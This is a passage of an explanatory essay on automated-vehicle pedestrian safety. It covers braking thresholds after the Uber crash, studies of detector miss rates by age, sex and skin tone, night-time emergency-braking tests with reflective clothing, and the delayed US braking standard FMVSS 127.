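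A system that waits for more evidence before braking can also miss real dangers. The emergency brake in *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) acts only after several consecutive scans show a danger. In simulated crossings, it braked needlessly in 1.1% of the trials without a collision, but failed to brake in 24.2% of the collisions it could have avoided. It is meant as a last-resort backup to another driving system, which makes such a high miss rate easier to defend. Uber's delay made a similar trade-off, but the only backup was a person.

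Even a high estimate of the harm from false alarms gives a low threshold for braking. Suppose one needless emergency stop in 100 causes a rear-end crash, and that crash does a tenth as much harm as hitting a pedestrian. Counting only these harms, a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, and the car should brake when the probability of hitting a pedestrian reaches 0.1%.

With current detectors, such a car would be almost undrivable. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) tested a standard camera detector on road scenes. When its misses at night were limited to 20% of objects, it produced between 43 and 117 false alarms per image. Many would be outside the car's path, and lidar and radar could rule out others, but a car that reacted to even a few would hardly move. If engineers instead keep a threshold that suits clear days, the detector misses 28 to 36%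 of objects at night, so people who walk after dark bear more of the risk.

A car can also respond in stages. Easing off the accelerator does little harm if nobody is there, so the same formula gives it a much lower threshold than an emergency stop. Uber's car had several seconds to slow down gently for an object it could not identify.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and resumed in December 2018. By then, the software could predict pedestrians crossing at any point on the road, and it kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object. Uber removed the one-second delay, let the car brake hard to reduce an impact and allowed braking to build up four times as fast. It also changed the frequency of its own radars so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. Uber put a second person back in the car and installed a camera that alerts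 operators who look away.

When Uber ran the new software on the sensor data from the crash, the software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking with more than four seconds left. Uber also told the NTSB that removing the delay had not increased false alarms. This suggests the delay had done little to prevent them, but Uber supplied both results, and by then it was testing only on a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph. At that speed, a car needs less than a third of the braking distance it needs at 45 mph, so it can take longer to confirm a hazard and still stop in time.

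## Tests of pedestrian detectors by age, sex and skin tone

A braking threshold protects two people equally only if the detector is equally good at finding both. Since 2019, researchers have tested this by running detectors on photographs in which people have drawn a box around each pedestrian and noted their apparent age, sex or skin tone. They compare miss rates, the share of each group that the detector fails to find. Detectors miss children far more often than adults, and at night they miss women slightly more often than men. The evidence on skin tone is much weaker than the headlines of 2023 suggested.

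The detector draws its own boxes, and researchers count a person as found if the two boxes overlap enough. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU):

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area inside both boxes}}{\text{area inside at least one of them}}$$

Most tests require an IoU of at least 0.5, and stricter ones require at least 0.75. A box of the right size reaches 0.5 if it is shifted sideways by no more than a third of its width, and 0.75 if it is shifted by no more than a seventh. For a person half a metre wide, those limits are about 17 and 7 centimetres.

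### Two tests from 2019

Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, used BDD100K, a collection of American street scenes. They divided pedestrians into lighter-skinned and darker-skinned groups with the Fitzpatrick scale, which predicts how easily skin burns in the sun. Skin tone was hard to judge in small images, so they kept only people whose bounding boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels. That left 487 people in the test images, 100 of them darker-skinned.

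The researchers ran eight versions of two standard detectors and scored them by average precision, which combines misses and false alarms into a number from 0 to 100. Under a strict standard for box accuracy, the average score was 67.1 for lighter-skinned people and 55.9 for darker-skinned people. Under the usual standard, the averages were 92.0 and 91.4. The detectors therefore found both groups about equally well, but drew less accurate boxes around darker-skinned people. This matters more for a car that judges distance by the height of the box, because a box that is a quarter too short makes the person seem a third farther away. A car with lidar can avoid this error.

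The gap remained when the researchers left out partly hidden people, and when they tested a detector on daytime images alone. At night that detector did better on darker-skinned people, but the night images included only 15 of them.

Chance could still explain the result. Wilson and colleagues calculated that a score based on 100 people could be off by 17 points, more than the 11-point gap. Confirming a gap of five points would take about 4,000 darker-skinned and 12,000 lighter-skinned people. All eight versions showed the gap under the strict standard, but they were all tested on the same 100 people. The researchers also report that the gap persisted on their larger set of training images, which is somewhat better evidence.

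*Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandão, 2019) compared 33 detectors on 589 pedestrians, about 41 of them children. Twenty-seven detectors missed children more often than adults, including all of the 24 most accurate. The gap averaged about 4 percentage points overall and 7 among those 24. (The paper prints these as 0.04 and 0.07 percentage points, but its ratios show that they are fractions.) Most detectors also missed women more often than men, but the gap was only about 1 point and could have been due to chance.

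Only two of the 33 detectors were deep neural networks, the type that now dominates, and the photographs were not taken from cars. Brandão's statistical test for the age gap compared detectors with each other, so it shows that they tend to agree about these 41 children, but not that the children are representative of children in general.

The most accurate detector missed children almost twice as often as adults, but it still found more children than the second most accurate detector did. A company that chose it for its overall accuracy would also be choosing the better of the two for children. Brandão points out that the decision would be harder if a less accurate detector were better for children, because the company would then be trading some people's safety for others'.

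### Eight detectors and 591 children

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, ran a much larger test, with eight deep-learning detectors and 8,311 images from four datasets of street scenes. Two annotators labelled people as children or adults and as male or female, and a third person settled disagreements. They left out anyone less than 50 pixels tall or more than slightly hidden, so the people in the test should have been fairly easy to find. After revisions, the paper gives these miss rates:

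| Detector | Adults | Children | Lighter-skinned people | Darker-skinned people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 12.64% | 42.47% | 5.21% | 3.80% |
| RetinaNet | 14.36% | 44.33% | 8.33% | 4.44% |
| Faster R-CNN | 5.24% | 26.06% | 5.91% | 3.30% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.12% | 26.57% | 5.21% | 3.04% |
| ALFNet | 36.62% | 53.47% | 42.55% | 43.98% |
| CSP | 37.74% | 50.42% | 61.38% | 64.77% |
| MGAN | 33.58% | 46.53% | 52.94% | 54.88% |
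| PRNet | 44.69% | 61.25% | 59.65% | 59.44% |
| Average | 23.75% | 43.89% | 30.15% | 29.71% |

The first four detectors recognise many kinds of object, and the last four specialise in pedestrians. All eight missed children more often than adults, and the difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset.

The average across all eight detectors understates the relative gap between adults and children for the best ones. Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN missed about 5% of adults and 26% of children, a ratio of about five to one. CSP had the smallest gap in percentage points, but only because it missed so many adults as well. It missed half of all children, so a company that chose the detector with the smallest gap would miss about twice as many children as it would with Faster R-CNN or Cascade R-CNN.

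Every group was harder to find at night:

| Group | Average miss rate by day | Average miss rate at night |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 18.80% | 37.72% |
| Children | 41.25% | 63.20% |
| Men | 17.24% | 33.20% |
| Women | 17.32% | 36.57% |
| Lighter-skinned people | 27.31% | 47.17% |
| Darker-skinned people | 27.16% | 44.01% |

The gap in miss rates between children and adults was about 3 percentage points wider at night than by day. But the percentages imply that only 71 of the 591 children appeared in night images, too few to show that darkness widened the gap. The ratio of children's miss rate to adults' fell from 2.2 by day to 1.7 at night, because the miss rate for adults doubled.

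The gap in miss rate between women and men was 0.09 percentage points by day and 3.37 at night. At night, all eight detectors missed women more often than men, and six of the differences were significant. The day and night images show different people, so something other than darkness, such as clothing, may have contributed to the larger gap at night.

Rain also raised miss rates. In the final analysis, three of the four specialist pedestrian detectors no longer had a statistically significant age gap in rainy images, but the percentages imply that these images contained only 20 children. With so few, even PRNet's gap of nearly 22 percentage points was not significant.

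### The skin-tone gap that disappeared

The first version of the paper, from August 2023, reported that detectors missed darker-skinned people 7.52 percentage points more often than lighter-skinned people, and 9.68 points more often at night. The paper's title featured this result. A King's College London press release, *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023), gave the gap as just over 7.5%. Biometric Update's *Autonomous cars may have a person detection bias problem with complexions* and Pesquisa FAPESP's *Driverless car, less attentive to minority groups* gave the same figure. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents listed the finding as a credible risk of harm.

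In the revised results, the overall gap is 0.44 points in the opposite direction and not significant. All four general detectors missed lighter-skinned people more often, three of them significantly. The age and sex gaps barely changed between versions. By April 2024, the researchers had renamed the paper *Bias Behind the Wheel*, and a software engineering journal published it in 2025.

The revised result fits the earlier study better than the original result did. Li and colleagues used the usual overlap standard, under which Wilson and colleagues had found almost no gap. The two studies are not independent, because Li and colleagues took their skin-tone labels from BDD100K, and the counts (2,724 lighter-skinned and 789 darker-skinned people) exactly match those of Wilson and colleagues' training images. Neither study rules out a small difference. For a detector with an average miss rate,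 the margin of error with this many people is about 3.6 points, so a gap of 7.5 points is very unlikely, but a gap of 2 or 3 points in either direction could easily go unnoticed.

Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024), in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, found that whether a detector does better on lighter- or darker-skinned people can depend on which photographs researchers select. They tested DETR, a newer type of detector, on FACET, a collection of photographs with detailed skin-tone labels. On the full collection, DETR found lighter-skinned people more often. When the researchers kept only photographs in which everyone had the same skin tone, it did better on darker-skinned people, but it still gave higher confidence scores to its correct detections of lighter-skinned people.

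In the photographs, DETR detected lighter-skinned people better than darker-skinned people in good light, but it detected both groups about equally well in dim light. These results did not support the idea that darkness causes the disadvantage for darker-skinned people.

### What a 3% share is worth

Children made up 591 of the 20,115 people with age labels, or 2.9%. An overall miss rate weights each group by its share, so closing the whole gap between children and adults would lower it by

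$$0.029 \times 20.14 \approx 0.6 \text{ percentage points}$$

The average detector would have to find 119 more of the 591 children to miss children at the same rate as adults. Finding 119 more adults instead would lower the overall miss rate by the same amount, but would lower the rate for adults by only 0.6 points. Engineers who judge a detector by its overall miss rate have no reason to prefer the first improvement, and will probably make whichever is easier.

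This calculation weights each group by its share of the test data, whereas average-loss training would weight it by its share of the training data, which could be higher or lower. Pathiraja and colleagues note that MS COCO, the dataset used to train DETR, shows 262,465 people, but that its exact composition is unknown. Training also minimises a more complicated error than the miss rate.

Children may well make up a larger share of the people on the road than of the people in the data. Brandão notes that 18% of people in France are under 15, but that photographers will find few of them on the street during school hours. A dataset recorded mainly during those hours would under-represent children compared with the traffic a car meets when they are travelling to school.

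Li and colleagues checked whether the small number of children in their test data had distorted the result. They randomly removed up to 80% of the adults, and the gap between adults and children hardly changed, which shows that it does not depend on the mix of people in the test. Because the detectors had already been trained, this check cannot show whether more children in the training data would narrow the gap.

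A low data share does not always come with a high miss rate. Women were 45% of the people with sex labels, and their miss rate differed from men's by about 1 point. Darker-skinned people were 22% of those with skin-tone labels, and their miss rate was not clearly different from that of lighter-skinned people. Children had the smallest share and by far the largest gap in miss rate, but they also differ from adults in ways that would make them harder to detect even if the dataset were balanced.

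### Why detectors miss some people more

Wilson and colleagues separate two effects that people often lump together as "biased data". When a group has few examples in the training data, the model has less to learn from, and the group also counts for less in the average error. Engineers can correct the second effect without collecting new images by giving the group more weight in training. When Wilson and colleagues did this for darker-skinned people, scores under the strict standard rose for both darker- and lighter-skinned people, but most of the gap remained.

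A child 1.1 metres tall at a distance of 20 metres looks as tall in a camera image as a 1.75-metre adult at 32 metres. If a detector can find only people above a certain height in the image, and first finds the adult at 60 metres, it will not find the child until the car is about 38 metres away. Li and colleagues found that children and undetected pedestrians both tended to have small bounding boxes. They did not compare children with adults who looked equally tall, so it is unclear how much of the detection gap between children and adults comes from size.

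Pathiraja and colleagues used the CARLA simulator to compare different pedestrians in the same town and weather. The detector DETR detected small bodies least well. Among pedestrians it correctly found, it gave lower confidence scores to small bodies at a distance, but not close to the car. This suggests that small size mainly delays detection, which is more dangerous at higher speeds. However, the study used only three pedestrian models for each body size, and simulated children may not move or dress like real ones.

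The simulation also showed that a gap between groups can shrink because detection gets worse for everyone. The largest difference in detection scores between body sizes fell from 9.45 points in clear air to 3.24 in fairly heavy fog.

Most of these tests leave out pedestrians who are largely hidden, although these may be the people in most danger. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) included them when testing eight detectors, including recent YOLOv12 models, on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. The labels showed which of 17 points on each person's body were visible. On average, the miss rate was 21.1 percentage points higher when a hip, knee or ankle was hidden, 12.2 percentage points higher when a shoulder, elbow or wrist was hidden, and 4.7 percentage points higher when a point on the head was hidden.

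A typical partly hidden pedestrian is someone standing behind a parked car, which hides their legs. The same car hides more of a child than of an adult, so a test that excludes partly hidden people may understate the gap in detection between children and adults. Khoshkdahan and colleagues could not check this because they did not label age.

The detectors' miss rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for people with their legs together than for people with their legs apart or a knee bent. It was also higher for people seen from the side than for people facing the car (by 3.0 points) or facing away (by 6.3). This is worrying because a person crossing the road is usually side-on to the car. The gaps hardly changed when the researchers kept only people more than 110 pixels tall in the image, so size does not explain them.

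A group's share of the data does not explain all of these gaps either. Three-quarters of the people had straight elbows, yet detectors missed them 4.9 percentage points more often than people with a bent elbow. When people were grouped by the direction they faced, those seen from behind were the smallest of the three groups but the easiest to detect. Some shapes may stand out better against a street. Brandão suggests that pose also contributes to the age gap, because children run, play and bend down more than adults.

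**Clothing.** Pathiraja and colleagues suspect that clothing matters because DETR seemed to use the whole person, not only exposed skin, but they had no images of the same person in different clothes. Tests of production cars show that clothing can matter, since two of three cars hit a dummy wearing reflective strips, according to The Star's *Car safety tech has ‘blind spot’ for high-vis jackets, study suggests* (2025).

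All of these gaps depend on the confidence threshold, which is how sure the software must be for a detection to count. Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested several thresholds. With no threshold, the larger YOLOv12 model missed 5.5% of people, and the gap between people with their legs together and everyone else was 4.6 percentage points. With a threshold of 0.75, it missed 51.3%, and the gap was 15.7 points. Raising the threshold to prevent needless braking, even with the same detector, may therefore increase the risk much more for some pedestrians than for others.

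### Wheelchair users and cyclists

Nobody can do the same calculation for wheelchair users, because the main driving datasets do not label them separately. DREDF (2025), an American disability-rights organisation, says that training data often leave out many disabled people, including wheelchair users. *From Camera-Based Sensing to Reasoning* (2025), a research review, finds that e-scooter riders, skateboarders and people with mobility aids have received little attention. An older dataset of mobility aids has more than 17,000 images, but *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) notes that they all show indoor scenes such as hospitals.

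Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026), in *PMMA*, tried to fill this gap with about 28,000 outdoor images of people using wheelchairs, walkers and canes. They trained seven detectors on some of the images and tested them on others. The best reached an average precision of 49.5 over a range of overlap thresholds. Newer designs were not reliably better. Faster R-CNN, which Wilson and colleagues had tested in 2019, scored 49.4, while the more recent RT-DETR scored 40.0.

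These scores do not show how often a car would miss a wheelchair user. The detectors had to tell nine categories apart, including a person pushing an empty wheelchair and a person pushing an occupied one. A detector that confused the two would score lower, although a car should brake for both. The camera was on a four-metre pole in a car park, and the people in the wheelchairs were graduate students who did not normally use them.

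Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification*, tested whether models could identify the type of wheelchair in a photograph so that a vehicle could accommodate its user. On a set of 467 photographs, the models did well on clear images but worse on heavily blurred ones. A model that does well on this task may still fail to detect a wheelchair in the road.

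One promising approach uses detectors that link images to written descriptions and can therefore look for things outside their training categories. *From Camera-Based Sensing to Reasoning* reports that one of these, Grounding DINO, has identified wheelchair users.

The choice of training examples can work against some cyclists. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of datasets, describes a well-known collection of cyclist images from Beijing whose training labels cover only cyclists who are more than 60 pixels tall, less than 10% hidden and free of motion blur. Training on these labels does not reward a detector for finding a distant cyclist or one emerging from behind a van, and may even teach it to treat them as background. *MicroVision* (2026) offers new images and detectors for e-scooters and similar vehicles, because most earlier work focused on pedestrians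 and cyclists.

### From single photographs to moving cars

A car takes many images of the same child as it approaches, so a detector that misses 26% of children in single photographs would not make the car miss 26% of children. If each miss were independent, Faster R-CNN would miss a child in five images in a row about once in 800 times, and an adult about once in 2.5 million. The relative gap between children and adults would therefore grow much larger, even as both risks became small.

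In practice, misses are not independent from one image to the next. A child who is behind a parked car in one image is probably still there a tenth of a second later, and is wearing the same clothes. The true rate therefore lies between one in 800 and one in four, and photographs taken separately cannot narrow that range.

Many self-driving cars also have lidar and radar, which can detect people the camera misses. Lidar does not depend on daylight, so it should help most at night. It may help less with detection gaps caused by body size, because a child reflects fewer laser pulses than an adult at the same distance. Brandão warns that lidar detectors can also learn from unbalanced data, and Pathiraja and colleagues point out that some cars rely on cameras alone.

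Even failing to detect a person for several seconds causes no harm if they stay on the pavement. Detecting someone also does not guarantee their safety. In the Tempe crash, the sensors detected Elaine Herzberg in time, but the software misjudged her path. Tests on single photographs cannot reveal such errors.

Jie Zhang, one of Li's co-authors, was more confident in the King's College London press release. Zhang acknowledged that carmakers do not release the details of their pedestrian detection software, but argued that they usually build on the same open-source systems and so must have the same biases. This is a reasonable suspicion about children, whom every detector in the study missed more often than adults. But it is weak evidence about any particular car, because companies can retrain an open-source detector on their own data and combine it with other sensors. One of the two biases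 reported in the press release was also later absent from the study's own findings, which shows the danger of inferring too much from research detectors.

Waymo's and Zoox's descriptions of their software do not include miss rates by age, sex or skin tone. The most useful figure would be the distance at which their cars first detect children and adults, by day and at night, using all sensors together. The companies could measure this from their driving logs, although they would first have to label which pedestrians are children.

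## Automatic braking for pedestrians after dark

Outsiders can buy an ordinary car with automatic emergency braking and test it on a track with a dummy, which they cannot do with a robotaxi. These systems use a camera, and sometimes radar, to detect an imminent collision, and they brake if the driver has not reacted. Although they only back up a human driver, their engineers, like those who build self-driving cars, had to decide which shapes count as people and how much certainty to require before the car brakes. The systems work worst at night, when most pedestrian deaths happen.

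### Who dies after dark

In 2024, 7,080 pedestrians died in traffic crashes in the United States, 76% of them in the dark and 20% in daylight, according to NHTSA's *Pedestrians* (2026). TRIP's *Addressing America's Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026) reports 6,529 pedestrian deaths and 1,148 cyclist deaths in 2025.

*Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State* (Jackson, Raymond and Macek, 2026), a report for the Governors Highway Safety Association, gives the share of pedestrian deaths in each age group that happened at night. The table combines those shares with NHTSA's counts and population figures. The two sources define the youngest groups slightly differently, so the first two rows are approximate.

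| Age | Share of deaths at night | Deaths at night per 100,000 people | Deaths at other times per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 | 49% | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 15 to 24 | 87% | 1.16 | 0.17 |
| 25 to 34 | 88% | 2.08 | 0.29 |
| 35 to 44 | 87% | 2.67 | 0.39 |
| 45 to 54 | 84% | 2.07 | 0.39 |
| 55 to 64 | 79% | 2.21 | 0.58 |
| 65 to 74 | 73% | 1.86 | 0.70 |
| 75 and over | 50% | 1.21 | 1.21 |

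Men die as pedestrians at 2.3 times the rate of women. At night, the pedestrian death rate is highest among people aged 35 to 44. At other times it rises with age, and is about three times as high for people aged 75 and over as for those aged 35 to 44. Automatic braking that worked only by day would therefore help the oldest pedestrians most, relative to their numbers. It would do much less for people aged 25 to 64, who account for about two-thirds of all pedestrian deaths.

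Children have the lowest death rates, although detectors miss them most often. These rates are per person and ignore how much people walk, so they don't show that walking is safe for children. Children between 10 and 14 are injured almost as often as the whole population (19 against 21 per 100,000) but die only about a sixth as often, perhaps because they do more of their walking by day and on slower streets.

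### Deaths and miles walked

A high number of deaths does not always mean a high risk per mile. Jackson and colleagues note that the United States has no good national data on how far people walk. Even so, the figures leave little doubt that a mile in the dark is more dangerous than a mile in daylight. If people do a share *s* of their walking in the dark, leaving out dawn and dusk, then

$$\frac{\text{deaths per mile in the dark}}{\text{deaths per mile in daylight}} = \frac{76.5}{19.9}\times\frac{1-s}{s}$$

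Walking a mile in the dark would be as deadly as walking a mile in daylight only if people did 79% of their walking in the dark. If they did 20%, it would be about 15 times as deadly, and if they did 10%, it would be about 35 times as deadly.

Poor visibility is probably not the only reason more pedestrians die after dark. In 27% of fatal pedestrian crashes, the pedestrian had a blood alcohol level of at least 0.08%, the legal limit for drivers in most states, and in 15% a driver did. Drinking is presumably more common at night. The type of road also matters, since 82% of the deaths on major through roads happened in the dark, compared with 55% on local streets.

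Missing sidewalks add to the danger. In 2024, 62% of pedestrian deaths happened in places where crash records noted no sidewalk, and according to NHTSA, 73% happened away from intersections. About one in six pedestrian deaths happened on an interstate or other freeway, and more than 80% of those freeway deaths happened after dark. According to Jackson and colleagues, the victims on freeways include stranded motorists, construction workers, first responders and tow-truck drivers, many of whom wear reflective clothing for work.

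Between 6 and 9 a.m., 12% of weekday pedestrian deaths occur, compared with 4% of weekend deaths, which is consistent with people walking to work or school. But the time of a death does not show whether someone was walking home from a night shift or could not afford a car.

NHTSA's fact sheet sorts deaths by age, sex, alcohol, place and time, but not by race or income, so it doesn't show whether poorer people or ethnic minorities bear more of the risk at night. It also excludes wheelchair users from its count of pedestrians, and the main driving datasets don't label them separately.

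### Fewer crashes, except on unlit roads

Much of the evidence on braking comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation that American insurers fund. Cicchino's 2022 study of police-reported crashes found that automatic braking for pedestrians reduces the rate of pedestrian crashes by 27%, according to IIHS's summary in *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). But as Kidd and Spivey note in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (2025), the study found no such benefit at night on unlit roads, where a pedestrian's risk of death is highest.

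Because of this gap, the brakes could prevent a much smaller share of deaths than of crashes. In a hypothetical set of 100 pedestrian crashes, 80 happen by day or under street lights and kill four people, while 20 happen on unlit roads and kill six. If braking prevents 27 typical crashes from the first group and none from the second, it prevents 27% of the crashes but only about 14% of the deaths. The example's overall fatality rate is close to the real one, since about one in ten pedestrian crashes was fatal in 2024.

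In track tests from a 2024 study by Kidd and other researchers, cars using low beams braked later and slowed less for a pedestrian dummy at night than by day. With high beams, they performed almost as well as by day. A driver who uses low beams to avoid dazzling oncoming traffic may therefore make the car worse at detecting pedestrians.

The technology has improved since the cars in the crash study were built. In night-time track tests by AAA, the American motoring organisation, cars avoided none of the collisions in 2019 but 60% in 2025, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving*. The article concludes that the technology is significantly reducing crashes at night, which goes beyond the evidence. A track test shows what a new car can do under chosen conditions, while crash rates also depend on older cars, faster roads and pedestrians who don't resemble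 the test dummy.

### Reflective clothing

Kidd and Spivey tested whether clothing that makes people easier for drivers to see also helps automatic brakes. They drove three small 2023-model SUVs at 25 mph toward an adult dummy on a crosswalk at night. The street lighting was either off or set to 10 or 20 lux, with 20 lux being the level the Federal Highway Administration recommends for crosswalks. The dummy wore black clothes, white clothes, a reflective running jacket over black clothes, or black clothes with reflective strips three centimetres wide on the limbs and major joints. It crossed from either side of the road, with up to three trials for each combination.

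In 167 trials, the Honda CR-V hit the dummy 84% of the time, the Mazda CX-5 88% and the Subaru Forester 2%. The table shows how much the cars slowed on average before reaching the dummy, where 100% means that the car stopped in time.

| Clothing and lighting | Honda | Mazda | Subaru |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black clothes, no street lighting, low beams | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Black clothes, no street lighting, high beams | 40% | 68% | 100% |
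| Reflective jacket, low beams, with or without street lighting | 0% | 53 to 62% | 100% |
| Reflective strips, low beams, with or without street lighting | 0% | 0% | 100% in all but one trial |

Under 20 lux of street lighting, the Mazda cut its speed by 84% for the dummy in plain black clothes, but did not brake for the dummy with strips added. The clothes were otherwise the same, so the strips probably caused the difference.

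Strips on the joints emphasise the movement of a walking body, which human drivers recognise easily. Kidd and Spivey suggest that an automatic system may instead detect separate bright pieces and fail to combine them into a person, though they could not inspect the software. This explains less well why the Honda also did not respond to the jacket, although a bright torso above dark legs might cause a similar problem. Sensors alone do not explain the results, because two of the three cars had radar as well as a camera, including at least one of the two that did badly.

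The test covered only one car of each model. It used strips on black clothing, but road workers and emergency crews usually wear them on bright fluorescent material. That material might keep the outline of the body intact. AAA has since tested the high-visibility clothing that roadside assistance crews wear, and at night its effect ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection, according to AASHTO Journal.

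Kidd still thinks governments should advise people to wear reflective clothing, according to Streetsblog's *Alarming Report Shows That Two Auto Braking Systems Can't See People* (2025). The advice makes sense as long as avoiding a collision depends first on a human driver. Suppose reflective strips halve the chance that a driver overlooks a worker, but also stop an automatic brake from working when it would have prevented half of the resulting collisions. The worker is then as safe as before. The worker is safer if the approaching car has no automatic brake, or one that handles strips as well as the Subaru's, but cannot know which car is coming.

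This puts the burden on manufacturers, since they, unlike people on the road, can change the software. IIHS president David Harkey called it "untenable" that safety clothing might make people harder for crash-avoidance technology to recognise.

### The US braking rule

In 2021 Congress ordered the Department of Transportation to set minimum standards for crash-avoidance technology. NHTSA issued the braking standard, FMVSS 127, in May 2024. It covers new cars and light trucks weighing up to 10,000 pounds and gave most manufacturers until September 2029 to comply. Harris, Cheatum and Brown explain in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (2026) that vehicles must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph. They must also detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness and brake automatically for them at up to 45 mph.

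NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year. The estimate covers the whole standard, including braking for other vehicles. Even if all 360 people were pedestrians, they would equal only about 5% of the number of pedestrians killed in 2024.

Manufacturers asked NHTSA to reconsider the standard. In November 2024 the agency made small changes, including a correction to the test in which an obstruction hides a crossing pedestrian, but denied their other requests (*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, Federal Register, 2024). The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the industry's trade group, said the standard would frustrate drivers and make vehicles more expensive without really improving safety. It challenged the standard in a federal appeals court in January 2025. The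 court paused the case the next month at the request of the new Trump administration, which wanted to review the standard.

On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from 2029 to September 2031, and the deadline for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032. The proposal is open to public comment for 60 days, and the 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA adopts it. The headline of the press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, reads as if the extension were already final. The agency says the technology has improved less than it expected. Its preliminary tests of 2025 models found that they still could not consistently avoid contact at high speed and in low light.

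Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary. This alliance of safety organisations and insurers points out that manufacturers already had more than five years to prepare and that 90% of new cars have some form of automatic braking. The group also finds it strange that the same department is speeding up the deployment of self-driving cars, which rely on automatic braking too.

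The 90% figure is weak evidence that manufacturers can meet the standard. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that twenty of them have kept a voluntary promise to fit automatic braking to nearly all vehicles up to 10,000 pounds. But the Honda and the Mazda that hit the dummy in most trials also had automatic braking. The Subaru is better evidence because it shows that an ordinary 2023 car could stop for a pedestrian in the dark at 25 mph. At 45 mph, the system would have to recognise the pedestrian from much farther away. NHTSA could have kept the deadline for lower speeds and delayed only the harder tests, but it proposes delaying the whole standard.

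A two-year delay would not necessarily lead to 720 deaths, because new cars replace old ones slowly and some manufacturers will meet the standard early. But every car sold without good night-time braking may stay on the road for well over a decade, so the effect of the delay would last long after 2031.

### How many needless stops are acceptable?

NHTSA is also asking for data on false alarms and on the dangers of unexpected braking. These data could change the case for the standard, because even a very low rate of false alarms would cause many needless stops nationwide. Americans drove about 3.3 trillion miles in 2025. If the standard caused one extra needless stop per 10,000 miles once every vehicle met it, drivers would experience about 330 million such stops a year. If one in 100 led to a rear-end crash, the result would be 3.3 million extra crashes, far more than the 24,000 injuries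 that the standard should prevent. At one extra stop per million miles, there would be about 33,000 extra crashes, many of which would injure nobody.

These rates are only illustrations, but they show why manufacturers worry about a requirement to brake for every pedestrian in the dark. Better sensors or software can reduce both needless stops and missed pedestrians, which is the strongest argument for giving manufacturers more time. That argument would be more convincing if manufacturers had to publish their false-alarm rates and night-time results in the meantime.

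### What a test protocol leaves out

Manufacturers tend to design for the tests they have to pass, so the conditions of a test affect which pedestrians their cars protect. In Kidd and Spivey's tests, the Mazda slowed down more than the Honda when the dummy wore black on an unlit road, but the Honda slowed down more when the dummy wore white under street lights. A test that used only one of these combinations would mislead buyers about which car brakes better in the other.

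The standard requires pedestrian braking at speeds up to 45 mph, which covers city streets and many larger roads. The Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg was within that range, at about 44 mph. But normal speeds on interstates and other freeways are above the limit, so the standard does little to protect a tow-truck driver working beside fast traffic. Current systems may be unable to stop in time from 70 mph, but slowing down would still make a collision less deadly.

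A car that passes the test only with high beams protects pedestrians less when its driver uses low beams. Street lighting can also make a system look better in a test than it would on a dark road. The Mazda did well for a dummy in black with 20 lux of street lighting, the recommended level at crosswalks, but most pedestrian deaths happen away from intersections, where there may be no lighting. *Creating a Safe System for Pedestrians at Night* (Lord, 2026) describes a research team's guidance on lighting and other measures for night-time safety. Better lighting would also help human drivers, including those whose cars have no automatic braking.

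Testing organisations use standardised dummies so that sensors will recognise them as people and laboratories can compare results. Kidd and Spivey warn that standardisation may encourage manufacturers to build systems that work for the dummy but not for the variety of people on real roads. They recommend testing with more kinds of clothing. The same reasoning supports using child dummies and dummies in wheelchairs, since tests don't reward systems for recognising people the tests leave out.

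If a rating adds up points, a car can make up for poor braking at night with good braking by day. A standard that requires cars to pass every test prevents this, but only for the conditions it tests. NHTSA had also planned to add pedestrian braking to its five-star safety ratings. Claims Journal's *NHTSA Agrees to Industry Request to Delay New Car Rating Updates* (2025) reports that in September 2025 the agency postponed the new ratings to the 2027 model year, after manufacturers complained that it had not published pedestrian crash test procedures.

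No test protocol can cover every pedestrian. Kidd and Spivey needed 26 combinations of clothing, lighting and direction for one adult dummy at a single speed. Adding a child, a wheelchair user and two more speeds would bring the total to 234, or about 700 trials per car at three trials each. Regulators have to choose a small part of that list, and they could start with the conditions in which most pedestrians die. In the United States, that would mean an adult in the dark, away from an intersection, on a fast road with no sidewalk.

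## Yielding to pedestrians as learned from human drivers

A self-driving car must decide whether to stop for someone waiting at the kerb, whereas automatic emergency brakes react to people already in the car's path. A model trained to imitate human driving learns when to yield from what human drivers did. American field studies suggest that drivers yield less readily to some pedestrians than to others, often to the disadvantage of those who are Black, although the results are inconsistent. A model could copy this pattern. A 2026 benchmark called FairYield tested general-purpose AI models for biased yielding, but those models had no special training in driving.

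### Whom human drivers stop for

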